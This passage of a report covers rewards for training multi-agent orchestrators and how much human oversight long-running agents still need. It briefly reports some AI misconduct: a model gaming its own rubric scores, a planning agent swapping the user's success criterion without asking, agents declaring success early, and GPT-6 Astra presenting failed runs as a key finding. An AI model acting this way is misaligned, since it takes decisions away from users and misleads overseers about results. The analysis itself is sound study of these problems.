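RAO needs a success score for every subtask, but subtasks that an orchestrator has just created rarely come with a test. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the delegating agent write a rubric, a list of weighted success criteria, before a subagent starts. The delegating agent can't change the rubric afterwards. When the subagent finishes, the same model scores the work against each criterion, and this score becomes the subagent's reward.

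For the history worker, the rubric might check that all payments are in the new file (weight 0.5), that the dates match the originals (0.3), and that the handoff includes a log (0.2). If the worker meets the first and last criteria and half meets the second, it earns 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85. If the model rates the subtask as not completed at all, the score is 0.

A model that writes its own criteria could make them easy. SERA therefore trains the writing of rubrics separately, against outside checks. It saves the state at the point of delegation, runs the subtask eight times, and has a program or an external judge decide which attempts succeeded. For each pair of a success with score $s_i$ and a failure with score $s_j$, the model pays a penalty of

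$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where $\delta$ is the margin by which successes should score higher. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2. A success at 0.85 and a failure at 0.75 lead to a penalty of 0.1, and a rubric that gives every attempt full marks pays 0.2 for every pair.

The penalty discourages useless rubrics, but it only checks whether successes score higher than failures. If successes score 0.95 and failures 0.7, the penalty is 0, but a failed subagent can receive 0.7 in ordinary training unless the model recognizes that the subtask is incomplete. The penalty also needs both successes and failures to compare, so it can't correct the scores on subtasks that always fail. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to game its own scores.

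SERA gives delegation a separate reward. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation's reward is the fraction of the tree's leaves below it, where a leaf is an agent that delegated nothing. If the task fails, every delegation gets 0. In the payment tree, each sub-orchestrator manages three of the six workers, so if the move succeeds, the root's delegation to each sub-orchestrator gets 0.5 and each delegation to a worker gets 1/6. This is meant to reward delegations that account for much of the work.

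Counting agents is a crude way to measure work, though. If the code sub-orchestrator used nine workers instead of three, the tree would have twelve leaves, and the delegation to it would earn 9/12 = 0.75 for the same code. Delegating the entire move to one sub-orchestrator would even earn the maximum of 1, although it only adds a layer of management. A wasteful tree still has to succeed to earn anything, and Lyu and colleagues limited depth to 3, which restricts how many layers can be added. They suggest weighting leaves by importance in future work.

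Their experiments cover six combinations of these rewards, all with the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same number of training updates. The scores are percentages, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward for subagents | Trained to write rubrics | Reward for delegation | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure (RAO) | No | No | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Success or failure | No | Yes | 68.9 | 51.3 |
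| Success or failure | Yes | No | 72.5 | 45.6 |
| Rubric score | No | No | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Rubric score | Yes | No | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Rubric score (SERA) | Yes | Yes | 74.3 | 65.1 |

TextWorld-Sync is a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen. Agents may need the same knife, or one may have to wait for another to open a door. Unlike the crafting game, it has no program that can check the subtasks, so RAO's rewards came from an external judge.

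Rubric scores alone did little in the kitchen. Training the model to write good rubrics added 9 points there, but only when the rubrics also set the subagents' rewards. With success-or-failure rewards, the same training lowered the kitchen score by 6 points. The reward for delegation helped only in combination with the other two changes, and only in the kitchen, where it raised success on the hardest tasks from 5% to 23%. RAO reached 3% on those tasks. The delegation reward made no clear difference in the crafting game, where jobs rarely interfere with each other.

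Writing specific rubrics for each subtask also helped. In the crafting game, they scored 72.3%, compared with 67.8% for one general rubric, both without rubric training. Having a large Kimi model write and apply the rubrics gave 73.1%. The small model's trained rubrics did slightly better at 74.8%, but the difference is close to the variation between training runs. Rewarding rubrics only for spreading out the scores lowered the result to 65.8%, probably because this also rewards distinctions between equally bad attempts.

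SERA called the external judge about 36,000 times while training on the kitchen tasks, compared with 148,000 for RAO. Training took 24 hours, compared with 13 for RAO, because the model had to write and apply rubrics and run extra attempts. But in the crafting game SERA trained faster, taking 24 hours compared with RAO's 30.

Both papers also help answer the question that Kimi's results left open. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, most of the benefit came from learning to delegate. Letting an untrained model delegate raised its crafting score only from 23% to 26%, and training a single agent raised it to at most 33%, but training the delegating model with RAO raised it to 69%.

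### What the 20-cent refund would teach

The four methods would draw different lessons from the payment move. Suppose the root manages all six workers directly and leaves the cents out of the history worker's brief. The worker copies the amounts in dollars, exactly as its brief requires, and the refunds fail. If any verifier or judge compares the worker's output only with its brief, the rewards are:

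| Method | History worker | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Swarm, at the end of training | Doesn't learn | 0 |
| M-GRPO | Up to 0.6 | 0.1 |
| RAO without the bonus | 1 | 0 |
| RAO with a bonus of 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| SERA | Up to 1 | 0 |

RAO and SERA assign the blame to the root, which did make the first mistake, but they also train the worker to treat copying amounts without checking the unit as acceptable. A rubric wouldn't help, because the agent that forgot to mention cents in the brief would probably forget to mention them in the rubric too. The reward would change only if the outside check tested the history together with the refund code.

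Under M-GRPO, the worker earns a reward of up to 1 in attempts where it happens to convert the amounts, so over many attempts it can learn to check units without being told. The same rule lowers the checkout worker's reward by 0.4, even though that worker did not contribute to the failure. Judging workers strictly by their briefs gives them a less noisy training signal, but it doesn't train them to handle anything the briefs left out.

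RAO's bonus gives the root 0.4 for a failed move because all six workers completed their assigned tasks. This is less harmful than it looks, since the root would receive 1.4 if the move succeeded and the workers did equally well, so success still adds 1 to its reward.

### Small models and convenient tasks

The largest system, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion parameters and the least published evidence. Zhang describes it as the only industrial system in the May 2026 survey that openly discloses reinforcement learning of the orchestrator, but the public material isn't detailed enough to reproduce the training. The experiments that change one reward at a time, by Gandhi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues, used a model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger model may delegate sensibly without a bonus, or it may exploit a rubric in ways that a small model doesn't.

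The crafting game also makes delegation unusually easy. Each recipe lists an item's parts, so the task is already divided into subtasks, and a tool reports how many levels of crafting each part requires. The prompt in the study by Gandhi and colleagues highly recommends delegation and gives a formula for a subagent's step limit. A program can check every subtask exactly. In the payment move, the root would have to work out the subtasks itself, and there would be no program to check whether a migration plan is sound.

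The subtasks in the crafting game are also smaller versions of the main task. Gandhi and colleagues point out that real work often involves different kinds of subtasks, such as searching, programming and checking, and that they trained a separate model for each domain. DeepDive is their most realistic test because it uses live web searches, but it has only 50 questions. The kitchen in TextWorld-Sync has some of the dependencies that make real projects hard, and SERA still failed on more than three quarters of its hardest tasks.

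### Training the decision to stop

As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that specifically trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The later methods don't do this either. SERA has separate rewards for solving, delegating and judging, but none for stopping.

All four methods indirectly train agents to decide when to stop. Hong and colleagues include stopping among the actions an agent can choose, and agents trained with RAO end their work by calling a function named "finish". If an orchestrator stops too early and the task fails, its reward is low, and training makes that choice less likely. But the final reward is a noisy measure of whether stopping was right, as it is for any single decision in a long run.

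A reward for success alone also gives an agent no reason to stop before it reaches its limit. Suppose the payment move has an 80% chance of working, and each further round of checks halves the remaining risk:

| Further rounds of checks | Chance of success | Gain from the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | |
| 1 | 90% | 10 points |
| 2 | 95% | 5 points |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 points |

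If the reward counts only success, another round is always worthwhile, but with a penalty per round equivalent to 2 percentage points of success, the orchestrator should stop after three. A step limit doesn't teach it to do so, because an agent gets no more reward for stopping after three rounds than for using every allowed step.

A developer could train the decision to stop or continue directly, as with a decision to delegate, by comparing the reward for stopping with the reward for continuing minus a penalty for the extra work. But the later gains in the table are so small that random variation could easily hide them.

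An agent sometimes needs to stop and ask for clarification. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. The company attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions.

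## What keeps people involved

Developers often describe a system as more or less autonomous, but autonomy has at least four separate measures:

- how long the system runs without a person stepping in
- which decisions only people can make
- how much of the output people review
- who bears the cost of errors

A system can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose the shop uses agents for two jobs. A tree of agents makes the payment move overnight on a test copy of the shop, and the owner goes through the result before switching it on. Meanwhile, a single agent answers customers' refund requests:

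| Measure | Payment move | Refund requests |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a person | 10 hours | 30 seconds per request |
| Decisions reserved for people | Going live | Refunds over $100 |
| Output that people review | All of it, before launch | 1 request in 50, afterwards |
| Who bears the cost of an error | Nobody until launch, then the shop and its customers | The shop, or a customer it wrongly refuses |

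The payment move runs much longer, but the refund agent is more autonomous in the way that matters to customers, because most of its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

### Ten steps or twelve weeks

Most deployed agents have run only briefly between human checks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and added 20 case studies. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers named reliability as their biggest problem because they struggled to ensure, or even check, that an agent's work was correct. Many therefore chose simple designs they could control. The ten-step figure partly reflects limits that developers set, so it doesn't show how far the agents could have gone. Models have also improved a lot since then.

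*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks. People provided hardware, budgets and research topics but weren't supposed to write code, debug it or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the research was rigorous, but the agents still needed human guidance.

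### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested what happens when one agent manages another in a real business. In the first phase, an AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office by itself and lost money. Staff talked it into selling items, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and ask it to approve financial decisions.

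Anthropic wanted the manager, Cash, to stop Claudius from giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which can cost a shop more than it saves on discounts. For example, a shop that sells $20 items and gives 100 discounts of $4 and 10 full refunds gives up $600. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it gives up $80 in discounts and $600 in refunds, or $680 in total.

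The shop nearly stopped having weeks with a loss, but Anthropic suspects this may have happened despite the manager. The new models, tools and agents arrived at overlapping times, so nobody can separate their effects.

Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. A staff member then told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their prompts.

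Fixed procedures helped more than Cash, the manager, did. Anthropic had Claudius look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was also more useful than Cash. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

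Claudius had no access to a payment system, so people kept control of purchasing and made every purchase themselves. They also restocked the shelves and helped the agents out of difficult situations with customers. Claudius once tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another time, it held a vote on what to name the chief executive, then announced that a staff member named Mihir had won the job. The shop operated for months, but the agents needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support".

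The errors cost little because they involved snacks and T-shirts in the office of the company running the experiment. Andon Labs took a larger risk in April 2026, when it opened a shop on a San Francisco street with an AI manager called Luna, a starting budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease.

### A software company made of agents

*Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems for Continuous Software Development* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TheBotCompany, a system built to work on software for days. It gives its three permanent managers more freedom. The planning manager chooses the next milestone and limits the number of work cycles. The execution manager then hires workers, gives each at most one task per cycle and decides when to claim that the milestone is complete. The verification manager checks that claim with its own workers.

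Hiring a worker means writing a file that describes its role and names the model it runs on. Managers can rewrite these files or retire workers as the project changes. They also decide which parts of earlier discussions a worker can see. A worker that checks another agent's code may see none of them, so that other agents' opinions don't influence it.

If the verification manager rejects a milestone, the execution team gets another attempt with half as many cycles. A milestone that starts with eight cycles can get four more, then two, then one. After at most 15 cycles, it goes back to the planning manager, which can divide it into smaller milestones. This stops the team from working forever on an impossible milestone.

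A person starts a project by answering two questions: what to build, and what would count as success. They also supply a code repository and a daily spending limit. After that, they can watch the agents on a dashboard, file requests for the planning manager to read before the next milestone, or stop everything and have it plan again. In four long test projects, nobody intervened after the start:

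| Project | Milestones | Hours | Cost | Completion claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of an Apple processor | 12 | 49.1 | $527 | 5.3% |
| Database engine | 4 | 2.6 | $33 | 0% |
| Compiler for LaTeX, a typesetting language | 95 | 62.9 | $700 | 18.6% |
| Python interpreter | 53 | 27.8 | $261 | 0% |

Together, the projects cost $1,521, or about $11 an hour. Workers accounted for 71% of the cost on average and planning for 10%.

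Lyu, Zhang and colleagues report that every project reached its main quality goal, but the LaTeX compiler did so only because the planning manager changed the goal. The original instruction was to produce PDF files bit-for-bit identical to those of an existing compiler. The planning manager decided that this was impossible and replaced it with a measure of how similar the pages looked. The project ended at an average similarity of 99.21%, when the manager concluded that it had run out of ideas. The new goal may be sensible, and the manager documented the change. But only the user can say whether nearly identical pages are good enough, and the harness didn't require the manager to ask.

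The team also averaged 53.2 out of 80 points in automated tests on five hard programming problems from a benchmark, while a single Claude Code agent with the same model averaged 43.6. The team did better on three problems and worse on two. On one of those two, it worked for 9.1 days and scored 62.9, while the single agent got all 80 points. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher average to coordination, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the division of labor. The team used 1.65 times as many output tokens per submission, the two systems may have made different numbers of submissions, and each result comes from a single run.

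All four long projects had clear technical tests, and the researchers wrote the instructions. A shop owner who can't say in advance how to test the result would probably have to step in more often.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work where success is harder to define. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

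The next round, in November, included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A model can easily have a high average score without finishing any tasks. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 in only about 2% of attempts. It would have to meet each criterion about 97% of the time to finish half of such tasks.

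In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An orchestrator could make a worker try again, but a judge with the same preference might approve the first attempt. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

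No model passed, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining test will always look unsolved. The tests also compared models, so they don't show whether a well-organized team would have done better.

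### What better models and harnesses have changed

These reports describe several obstacles to leaving agents alone. Some have become much smaller, but for different reasons:

| Obstacle | Have better models eased it? | Have better harnesses eased it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | A little | Partly |
| Drift away from the goal | Partly | Mostly |
| Declaring success early | Partly | Mostly, where there is a good test |
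| Review that can't keep pace | Partly | Partly |
| Token cost | Yes, for a given level of ability | Partly |
| Permissions | A little | Mostly |
| Liability | No | No |

Unclear goals keep people involved because neither a harness nor a better model can supply a preference that the user never expressed, though a good model may notice that something is missing. People often discover what they left out only when they see the result, which is why Cursor's team rewrote its instructions between runs. *Long-running Agents* (2026), an engineer's overview of these systems, recommends writing testable completion criteria in a file before the run, so that the agent can't quietly change them. TheBotCompany asks for such criteria, but its planning manager could still replace them, whereas a stricter harness would have required it to ask the user first.

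A long run can drift from its goal because repeated summarizing can drop an important condition. Harnesses can prevent much of this by storing the goal outside the context window. *Long-running Agents* reports that Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs, so its harness ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff file. But stored notes help only if they are worded correctly. TheBotCompany's planning manager kept a list of approaches that had made the LaTeX compiler worse. One entry described a failed layout change to paragraphs, so the manager tried the same change on headings. The result passed verification, and only the next round of planning revealed that the pages had become less similar. The planning manager undid the change but later proposed another version of it, which the verification manager rejected.

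*Agents can declare success too early.* A harness can keep an agent working until the tests pass, restart it and ask whether it has finished, or have a separate agent check the work. These methods work much less well when there is no reliable test, and better models haven't solved that problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) conclude that AI can't yet do so but will claim that it can. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

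*Review.* Cursor's agents averaged about 180 commits an hour over a week. If a person needed two minutes to review each commit, an hour of the agents' work would take six hours to review. A test suite like the one used for the C compiler can replace much of this reading, and a good record can speed up the rest. The 936 AI scientists kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the files they came from. A reviewer can use the ledger to check any one number quickly, but not to judge whether the study was worth doing.

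Better models need fewer corrections, but reviewing their work still takes time. If a person needs $V$ hours to review a piece of work and $F$ hours to fix it when it's wrong, which happens with probability $q$, delegation takes up

$$V + qF$$

hours of that person's time. Suppose a job would take someone eight hours, a review takes two and a repair takes five. If 80% of results need repair, delegating takes 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 hours and saves only two. If 20% do, it takes three hours. Even a perfect agent can't reduce this below two hours unless the person reviews less.

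Reviews may also get harder. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. A missing file is easy to spot, but noticing that a plausible conclusion comes from a badly designed experiment may require someone who could have designed a good one. Showing people more of the work doesn't necessarily reduce their workload either. When TheBotCompany's dashboard began to show agents' work live, users who saw a worker going wrong wanted to correct it immediately, but the system only let them file requests for later.

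*Token cost.* Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI puts the decline at a factor of 13 in a year. At that rate, the four TheBotCompany projects would cost about $117 a year later. Total spending can still rise, because people use better models and give them more work. OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Harnesses help mainly by preventing unexpected costs. TheBotCompany, for example, slows down as it nears its daily limit and pauses when it gets there.

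Human review often costs more than the tokens. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, 15 hours of review cost about as much as all the tokens for those four projects.

*Permissions and liability.* A harness can keep passwords away from the agents and give each agent only the access its job requires. It can also save an agent's state while a person considers a request, so that waiting uses no computation. But a large hierarchy can produce more requests than one person can answer. If 100 workers each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, one person would need 100 minutes to answer an hour's questions. The developer has to replace most approvals with rules and leave only the most important decisions to people. The harness can record who approved what, but if a shop's agents charge 300 customers by mistake, a person or a company still has to repay them.

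### What people would still have to do

There is good evidence that some of these obstacles are temporary. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, such as deception. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, so human guidance on how to do the work was apparently no longer useful there. Similarly, on a smaller scale, people used to do Epoch's chart task themselves and now partly automate it.

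Both cases had a clear way to recognize success, though. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose which failures to work on, and deliberately picked ones that public benchmarks could measure. In the Navier–Stokes run, people also chose the problems and moved agents between them. Agents might have been able to make those choices, but OpenAI didn't report a run in which they did.

The argument that some obstacles are permanent rests on a feature of delegation in general. People who delegate a task know more about what they want than whoever does the work, and less about how the work went. This is true with a capable employee as well as an AI agent. A company that hires an excellent accountant still decides how much risk to take, and usually has someone else check the accounts. Giving the AI shopkeeper a manager didn't remove this problem, because the manager needed instructions and supervision too.

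People can delegate without checking everything, however. Suppose a review takes $100 worth of someone's time and catches every error. If an error would cost $2,000, the review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. If an error would cost $200,000, as closing the old payment provider's account too early could, the threshold falls to 0.05%. As agents improve, people can therefore stop reviewing reversible work where errors cost little long before they stop approving decisions like closing the account.

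If Epoch's experience is typical, people now spend most of their time with agents finding and fixing mistakes, and better agents could remove much of that work. The remaining decisions may take only a few minutes, but they depend on what people want. In the payment move, better agents could convert the amounts to cents and notice the paused subscriptions without help. But they couldn't know whether the owner would rather close the shop for a day or accept a small risk of charging some customers twice, unless the owner told them.
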